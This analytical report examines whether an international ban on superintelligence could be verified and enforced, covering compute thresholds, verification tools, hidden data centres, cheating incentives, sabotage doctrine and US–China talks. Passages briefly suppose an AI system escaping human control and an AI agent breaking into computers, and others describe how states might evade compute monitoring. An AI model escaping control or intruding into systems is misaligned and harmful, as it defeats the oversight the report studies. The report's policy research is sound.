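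A rule that inspectors can verify therefore has to limit something they can measure, such as training compute, and lawmakers have to hope that this measure tracks the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a developer stayed below a compute limit doesn't show that the limit was set at the right level.

Research leaves the fewest traces. A few people with ordinary computers can start developing a new training method, and nobody can take it back once it has been published.

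### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, shows what the 2025 Statement's demand might look like as a treaty. Its limits on compute are deliberately low:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
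| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

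The 16-chip rule follows from the compute limits. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days. The rule affects almost no private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council, with a technical body under it. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but inspectors would have continuous access. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. A training run between the two limits would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

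The draft gives each country 120 days to list and consolidate every cluster larger than 16 H100s. That deadline looks optimistic even by the draft's own timetable for finding clusters, which allows one day for those above 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

The rule for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, is a more serious weakness. The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could still use their own intelligence services, but the agreement would be weakest at assuring each country that its rival was complying, which is the assurance both need most.

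Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign this treaty soon, so they describe a possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin by making a joint declaration, exchanging some information and researching verification. Next they would tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits and test the checks before adopting the full treaty. In the last two stages, the world would work on the safety problems and, once it had solved them, build superintelligence.

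Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. A single, cautious project under global monitoring would then build superintelligence. These conditions make the scientific-consensus condition more specific, but the draft has no equivalent of the public buy-in condition. The council would decide by consensus, so either the American or the Chinese government could keep the ban in place, and the two could lift it together without asking anyone else.

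### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* every year, a model that takes *C* operations now will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. The requirement falls a hundredfold, from the draft's upper limit to its lower one, in ln 100/ln *r* years, which is 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and 2.6 years if *r* is 6.

After that time, a model that developers could once train only by breaking the ban would need no permission at all. The 16 chips that anyone may own would get there gradually:

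| Years after the agreement starts | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 122 days | 81 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days | 9 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3 days | 1 day |

*Time that 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ operations at the start.*

The council could lower the limits as progress continues. But if progress is threefold a year, it would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years to preserve the original two-year margin. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the rule would begin to affect small businesses and enthusiasts.

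Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, gives a central estimate of sixfold improvement a year. Its estimate for the models with the best algorithms is ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a related figure for the cost of running models of a given ability, which falls by a factor of 3.2 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware.

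| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language-model training | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 years (2.5 to 7.9) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | 9 times (3 to 40) | 2.1 years (1.2 to 4.2) |
| Cost of running models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.9 years (2.4 to 10.7) |

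Some evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress helps small projects much less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the innovations usually credited with a 22,000-fold gain over a decade may give only a 20-fold gain at about 10¹⁶ operations. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives another breakdown, in which only about a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take around 50 years to fall a hundredfold.

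If this pattern holds, people with small clusters would catch up more slowly than the table of days suggests. But the draft's limits are at least a million times higher than 10¹⁶, so the reassuring figure may not apply to them.

Steady yearly rates are also misleading because progress can come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, at the scale of 2023 models, to one change in network design, the move to the transformer. A council that lowered its limit by two thirds every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly much too lax.

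Some of this erosion has already happened. If training efficiency triples each year, 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would achieve roughly what 3 × 10²⁴ achieved when Scher and colleagues published the draft. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

### Why the draft restricts research

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Algorithms have also improved threefold a year, so the combined effect is like having 15 times as much compute each year. A limit on compute would stop the growth in compute, but algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would eventually have to stop research on better algorithms or monitor home computers. They consider such monitoring morally undesirable and possibly unworkable.

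The draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on more efficient AI chips and their manufacture. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish research on prohibited topics. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or driverless cars, would remain legal.

Inspectors would check these limits mainly through people. They would interview researchers, track where former AI specialists work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to what is banned. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, since a new technique would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research.

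How well interviews work depends on how many people governments would need to keep in touch with. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with that many. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Interviews would probably expose a project that recruited hundreds of well-known researchers, but they would be much less likely to expose one run by three people with a good idea.

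The harm to science would be large and hard to confine. The transformer came out of work on machine translation, which looks like the kind of specific application the draft allows. A strict regulator would have had to stop that work before anyone understood its importance, while a lenient one would have allowed it. Alignment researchers would have similar trouble, because many of them study how to train models differently, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. Yet the draft makes these researchers' success a condition for ending the ban.

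Governments have restricted ideas before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996, although businesses and ordinary people increasingly needed it to protect their communications. General AI research has at least as many ordinary uses, so a ban could do similar harm more widely.

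The case for a research ban is stronger if algorithmic progress would otherwise continue at its past rate, which is doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites headcount growth of roughly 140% a year at AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT. If governments banned large training runs, companies would have less reason to hire these people, and progress would probably slow. Governments could start with the compute limit, measure how fast small models were improving, and restrict research only if the limit was eroding quickly. But a breakthrough like the transformer might give them no time to react.

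### Which checks are ready?

The simplest methods are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres and chip factories as currently deployable, though labour-intensive. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could also start with little preparation, but they may fail if everyone involved in a violation is loyal and lies well. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access can often substitute for technology that doesn't yet exist.

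Inspectors are less well equipped to deal with a government determined to deceive them. The strictest level of audit in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* includes taking sample chips apart and continuously monitoring for deception, but its proponents said it was not yet feasible.

Inspectors could eventually do much of the checking with instruments. A data centre's owner would declare what the chips had done, and inspectors would rerun parts of that work to check that the results matched. They would also compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, using power meters to judge how busy the chips were. For example, 1,000 H100s running at training speed for 30 days can perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the owner declares only 1.4 × 10²⁴, the missing 1.2 × 10²⁴ would be enough for a banned training run.

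*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check, a device that would record a short digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the declared work produced traffic with the same fingerprints. They would not need to copy the data itself. The method covers only data centres that inspectors already know about.

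Chips could also record their own activity. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chips secure enough to withstand a capable state that feared getting caught would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. Factories would then need up to four years to produce the new chips, although Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing ones in one or two years. Baker and colleagues give no date for the technical methods they list. They expect that states could get around both on-chip features and external devices until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

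*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to check results without revealing secrets. The positive conclusion is more impressive because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress, efficient training across several small sites, and military use of the same chips. But the five years only start when governments make the effort, and if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a given capability would need 243 times less compute by the end of that period.

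Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. That seems to contradict this verdict, and Aaron Scher is an author of both documents. The two documents differ mostly in what happens when a check is inconclusive. Under the draft agreement, inspectors are on site permanently and can switch the chips off. Harack and colleagues want states and companies to be able to keep using AI, even for secret work, while proving that they obey the rules. The draft agreement is possible sooner because it requires AI users to give up more.

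These assessments are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports and the same small group of specialists appears repeatedly in the literature. The assessments also study different thresholds. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Under the draft's assumptions, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues' findings are therefore evidence that a limit like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill could be checked, but much weaker evidence that anyone could find 17 chips in an office building.

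### Hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and ask which part would fail first as the compute limit falls. They think that governments could control known chips and track new ones even at low limits, and that the first task to become impossible would be finding chips that already exist. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and there are far more ordinary buildings of that size to search.

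The research group Epoch AI has tried to map the world's AI chips from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located the data centres housing 15% of 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 78% to the companies that own them. Governments would do better, because they can demand sales records and question suppliers. But a thousand H100s, about one in 20,000 of the world's frontier chips, could exceed the draft's upper limit in less than two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

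If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the danger from hidden chips would be greatest at the beginning and then decline, because nobody could add to the hidden stock and AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years. This assumes that algorithms would not improve faster than the hidden chips went out of use. The early danger is another reason to record chip sales before any agreement exists, and the records would also help enforce ordinary export controls.

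### What a limit on training misses

The draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, but better instructions or more computing time per question can improve their answers without changing the models. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body test models regularly and adjust the limits. Testing might reveal such gains, but neither measure could undo them. Many existing models are free to download, so no government could recall every copy.

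The draft also assumes that existing models are not good enough at AI research for their use to matter much. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025. It looks doubtful now that METR has found that using AI in research was speeding up Anthropic's progress. If running a permitted model can produce better algorithms, inspectors have to check what people use models for as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more intrusive and might become impossible. A prohibition that began in 2027 would therefore need stricter checks than those in the draft, or would have to withdraw some of the most capable models.

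Someone might also find a route to superintelligence that needs little compute. Human brains learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and gaming hardware out of their analysis. No current verification scheme covers this possibility, although nobody has shown that anyone is close to finding such a method. A limit on large training runs would still be worthwhile if it blocked the route that companies are taking now.

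### How much surveillance would it take?

Under the draft agreement, officials could read training code and data, follow chips from factory to data centre, and track where certain scientists work. The United States and China would question each other's researchers. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence would probably discourage the researcher from reporting its violations. Confidential reporting channels and offers of asylum would help, but they would be most useful to people who could leave the country.

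Scher and colleagues reply that a controllable superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. The reply is strong for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would see certain intrusion now in exchange for protection against a remote danger. The reply also doesn't show that a government with these powers would use them only for AI.

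Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend limiting it to very large computing projects, using technology that keeps data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Nuclear inspections are the usual model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers them tool by tool. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and few citizens notice them.

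A compute limit can work in much the same way only while it is high. At 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would deal with a few companies and governments. If algorithmic progress forced the limit down to what one expensive chip can do, they would have to watch private individuals, and the first of Baker and colleagues' safeguards would disappear. The pace of that progress therefore affects civil liberties as well as safety. People who want to avoid mass surveillance have to accept either limits on some research or a prohibition that may stop working after a few years.

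### Which rules could inspectors check today?

With the methods available in December 2026, the answer differs greatly from one rule to another:

| Rule | Could inspectors check it now? |
|---|---|
| Nobody runs an undeclared data centre with well over 10,000 AI chips | Yes, in most cases |
| New AI chips go only to declared sites | Probably, if the chip-making countries cooperate |
| The chips at a declared site stay switched off | Yes, with inspectors there |
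| Declared sites run existing models but train nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP | Partly now, and perhaps reliably after five years of serious work |
| Nobody keeps more than 16 H100s outside declared sites | No |
| Nobody does forbidden research | No, though a large project might come to light |
| Nobody has built a superintelligence | No, because there is no agreed test |

The bluntest rules are the easiest to check. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power far more easily than they can confirm that it is only running existing models and not training new ones. A government that wanted a verified international halt in 2027 would probably have to shut down many of the largest sites, including some that people rely on for everyday services. Waiting for better verification tools would avoid much of that disruption, but developers would have more capable models by then.

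Compliance with a national law is easier to verify than compliance with a treaty. American regulators could demand a company's records, question its employees under oath and enter its data centres without negotiating with China. These powers would let them enforce the Sanders–Casar pause fairly well against known American developers, though they could not find every small cluster.

Work on better instruments, which Fist and colleagues also recommend, could begin without agreement on a ban. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes with willing companies, and contests in which outside teams try to defeat the equipment before any government has to rely on it.

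## Could a prohibition be enforced on those who refuse it?

A government can enforce a ban on superintelligence against companies on its own territory, because it controls the police, the courts and the electricity supply. It has no such control over other countries, so the ban is harder to enforce against a country that has the chips and engineers to build superintelligence and either refuses to join or joins and then cheats.

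### Enforcement within one country

Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to adopt these measures:

- licences that companies must obtain before developing a system and again before releasing it;
- liability for the companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement;
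- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

Licences matter most for superintelligence, because a regulator can refuse one before anything has gone wrong. Liability applies only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 10% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $0.1 trillion, or 1% of that. Criminal liability in Aguirre's version also applies only once a system has done harm. The Sanders–Casar bill would punish reckless development itself, which is better suited to superintelligence because the harm might destroy the courts.

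Governments also have some influence over foreign companies because they can exclude them from their markets. The European Union can't arrest an executive in California, but it can stop the company from selling in Europe. That is a serious threat to a firm that depends on subscriptions, though less so if the firm expects superintelligence to be worth more than all its present customers.

None of these measures would restrain a government that wanted superintelligence for itself. A national ban that exempted the armed forces would not reassure a foreign rival.

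### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to break an international prohibition in secret. Obeying is worth 0. If the government finishes a superintelligence before others catch it, it gains G, and if they catch it first, it loses F. Let p be the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, so it is worse than obeying only if p is greater than G/(G + F).

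To deter cheating when the prize is 100 and the penalty is 150, the others need a better than 40% chance of catching the cheat in time. If the prize is 1,000, they need 87%.

| Penalty | Chance needed if the prize is 100 | Chance needed if the prize is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40% | 87% |
| 1,500 | 6% | 40% |
| 9,000 | 1% | 10% |

Harsh penalties can make up for poor detection, but only if a country thinking of cheating believes that the others will impose them. Ending all trade with China would hurt the country that did it, and a threat of nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe.

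Stopping a cheat in time also requires inspectors to find the project, governments to agree to act, and the action to work. If the chances of these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the chance of all three is about 58%. A 58% chance of being stopped would deter a government that valued the prize at 100 but not one that valued it at 1,000.

The cheating government's own view of the danger matters at least as much. Suppose the prize is still 1,000 and the penalty 150, and that losing control of the superintelligence would mean a loss of 1,000 for the government. If it puts the chance of this at 10%, the others need an 84% chance of stopping it to deter it. At 40% they need 57%, and at 50% the government expects to gain nothing by cheating even if nobody is watching. Persuading leaders that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore replace a good deal of policing. But the government most confident that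 its project is safe is the hardest to deter, and its judgement is the one others should trust least.

The model includes only penalties that arrive before a cheating government finishes building superintelligence. Most laws can still be enforced after the crime. A bank robber who gets away with the money is no stronger than the police, so they can arrest him a year later. But a government with an obedient superintelligence might be able to break any sanctions, disable its rivals' weapons or dictate terms. If the superintelligence were disobedient, punishing the government that built it would help nobody. Enforcement therefore has to stop the project before it succeeds, because the threat of later punishment adds little.

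### How much time would the others have?

Breakout time is the time a country needs to build the forbidden system once it openly breaks the agreement. The other countries have to notice, decide and act within that time.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets countries keep their AI chips under inspection, which preserves useful services but makes the breakout time short. If an H100 runs at the speed the draft assumes, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 of these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's upper limit, in about 12 days. Under the dispute procedure, the accused government has five days to explain itself and, if the council calls for an inspection, another 24 hours to open the site. Half of the 12 days could pass before anybody imposed a sanction, and sanctions usually take months or years to hurt an economy. A run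 of that size would be hard to undo, though it would not necessarily produce superintelligence.

If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. People would lose most of the AI services they use today. Scher and colleagues also describe some intermediate options, which they left out of the draft:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.
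- New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences.
- The largest data centres could move to third countries, which could seize them if a government left the agreement.

These measures would lengthen the breakout time without giving up existing AI. But each would give a foreign government the power to switch off systems that hospitals and banks may depend on, and that government might be tempted to use it in an unrelated dispute.

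A country could leave the agreement legally only after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that was leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, but its refusal would warn other countries of its intentions. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop it.

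### Sanctions and force in the draft agreement

A prohibition that covered too few countries would mainly delay its own members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025 about how long others would need to reach the level where the leaders had stopped, and reaching superintelligence could take much longer. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, six months would reduce a 50% risk to about 47%, and two years to about 40%.

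The draft therefore starts with the two leading countries and uses their influence to bring in the rest. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Because so few companies make this equipment, the threat is strong against almost every country except the United States and China.

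If a country went ahead anyway, the coalition would escalate:

1. It would raise the concern with the country and ask for an explanation or an inspection.
2. It would restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
3. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military action.

In an emergency, members could go straight to the third step. They would have to keep any attack proportionate, explain publicly what would end it, and stop once the threat was gone. They could not use it to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might well retaliate.

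The draft also makes it easier to justify an attack than its emphasis on last resorts suggests. It presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the coalition doesn't have to prove intent, which it could rarely do in time. But the lower limit is 10²² operations, far below the largest models of 2023, so a government could be accused of endangering humanity over an unapproved project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Preventing an attack on such a project would then depend heavily on the requirement of proportionality.

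The procedure is weakest against the two countries that lead the coalition, the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection or a finding that it had broken the agreement, and both also have vetoes in the Security Council. A member with credible evidence may attack on its own, and the council reviews the attack afterwards, but either country could block a finding against itself there too. If China thought the United States was cheating, its realistic options would be to protest, leave the agreement or risk a war between nuclear powers.

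Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the sanctions and airstrikes against Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft could probably stop a middle-sized country that depended on imported chips, but it could only give the United States and China reasons to restrain themselves.

### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can restrain each other without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at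 first and ultimately with strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. The three think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the present situation.

MAIM's great advantage is that nobody has to sign anything. In the model, every rival with a capable intelligence service raises the chance that someone stops the cheat in time. But MAIM would not bring about what the 2025 Statement demands. The threat is aimed at a country that tries to get ahead alone, so it wouldn't obviously apply to two governments that agreed to build superintelligence together. Scientists and the public would also have no say.

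Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but see several ways it could fail. Attacks on data centres don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so deterrence would delay progress rather than end it. The most valuable AI projects will probably also become harder to attack, partly because AI systems can find and repair the projects' weaknesses. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, the only threat left would be missile strikes, which would mean threatening war instead of sabotage.

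A government might also attack a building because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. If the chance of such a mistake were 1% a year, the chance of at least one during a 20-year prohibition would be about 18%. Nuclear deterrence carries a similar risk, but a missile launch is a much clearer signal than a training run, and the level of AI that counts as threatening would keep changing. Deterrence also works only if each side believes the other would attack, and a leader who thinks superintelligence is just marketing will not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it.

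An unrestrained race could also lead to war. A country that expects its rival's AI to make it helpless has a motive to strike first, whether or not any government has announced a deterrence doctrine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether a race or deterrence under MAIM is more likely to end in nuclear war, and they leave open whether governments should pursue deterrence. A clear advantage of a treaty with inspections over MAIM is that a suspicious government can ask to inspect a facility before deciding whether to attack it.

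### Is racing in a country's own interest?

If enforcement against the United States and China depends mostly on their own restraint, it matters whether restraint is in their interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that people who favour racing usually assume. Those people describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

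| What a country gets if | Neither races | Only it races | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is a prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They make three changes:

- A race in which both take part is worth 1 instead of 2, because of the catastrophes it makes more likely. An AI system might escape control, but there could also be a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the system, a gradual loss of human power, or a series of shocks that society can't absorb. Even perfect alignment would fix only the first of these.
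- Racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Its lead could be small, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. If AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the country might lose control of them before it could use them.
- Mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 3, because countries that cooperate can work together on safety and have less reason to fight.

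With these payoffs, a country does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but must each decide whether to leave for a hare. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little. Inspections matter so much in their account because a country that knows its rival will hold back is no longer tempted to race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it still would be.

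The case for keeping a lead starts from the fear that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. That year an official American commission on China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Someone who holds this view would find the 0 in the last column of the table far too mild, because a permanent world dictatorship might be nearly as bad as extinction. A lead can also serve safety, because a country two years ahead of its rival can stop for a year when its systems begin to look dangerous and not fall behind.

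A lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses the extra time to be careful, and a lead of about six months doesn't leave much time. Trying to extend it may also persuade the rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries, that developers published many advanced models, and that governments were investing little in the frontier. They concluded that no real race to AGI had begun, and cited a study that found no good public evidence that China was racing. That conclusion now looks weaker than their argument, at least for the United States, where the president openly describes AI as a contest with China. But if it was right about 2025, supporters of a lead are partly responsible for starting the race they fear.

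Controls on chip exports preserve an American lead, and they would also let a coalition deny chips to countries that refused a prohibition. The two purposes look much the same to the Chinese government, so a government that hoped to recruit China would have to show which one it was pursuing, for example by offering access to chips under inspection.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice. The day before, he had posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised to stay ahead of China and everyone else (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*).

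In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His term therefore covers AI in general, including chatbots and image generators, not only AI that greatly outperforms all humans. When he said "We will only encourage super intelligence", he was rejecting limits on the whole industry. A later American agreement on "super intelligence" may have nothing to do with the systems the 2025 Statement would prohibit.

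That applies to the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House announced a few days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington. China's statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and, separately, to create a channel for defusing serious incidents. They did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

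In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger for using the channel might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify the other side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made any talks harder.

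The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue between the two countries would continue in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. This agenda would not limit what either country may build, but it resembles the first of the six stages that Scher and colleagues describe. The steps they recommend taking now include AI hotlines.

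Chinese statements are friendlier to international rules but don't call for a prohibition. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries had an equal right to develop and use it. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2026 Xi said that no single country should dominate AI and called for international cooperation, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the two countries' exchanges on AI as candid and constructive, and as part of trade talks. After the summit, China presented the dialogue as a way to advance AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with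 US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

A Chinese diplomat could use these principles to support a treaty that kept AI under human control. But an equal right to develop AI is hard to reconcile with a council of two that denies chips to everyone who stays out. China would probably see existing American export controls as the kind of obstruction it opposes. China could accept a prohibition only if it bound the United States just as tightly and promised other countries a share in the AI that remained legal.

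The governments that most want limits on AI have the least power to impose them. The day before Trump spoke, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre. Neither the United States nor China signed it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the two countries to talk, as the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. He asked for dialogue and shared information but did not ask either country to stop.

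### Who would control the enforcers?

An organisation that could stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence would itself be very powerful. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and criticised the 2025 Statement when it appeared, made this objection in a debate with Max Tegmark in late 2025. Ball doubts that scientists can show a superintelligence to be safe without building one. A ban that lasts until they have shown this would therefore need an approved place to build one, most likely owned by a government or a group of governments. This would give organisations that already have armies a monopoly on the most powerful technology in history.

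Tegmark answered that he wanted AI to meet the kind of safety standards that already apply to medicines and aircraft. Countries enforce these without a world government, and each would have its own reasons to adopt them for AI, since no government wants its companies to build something that could overthrow it. This is a good answer on domestic enforcement, but it is less convincing about countries that refuse, because drug regulators don't threaten foreign laboratories with military force.

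Ball's prediction partly fits the most detailed plan available, by Scher and colleagues. They leave open exactly how the ban would end, but list a cautious AI development project under global monitoring as one possible condition. Until then, two governments would decide how much computing power everyone else may use. Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control would limit abuse, but their draft gives other countries only a right to debate and recommend, and gives those countries' voters no role.

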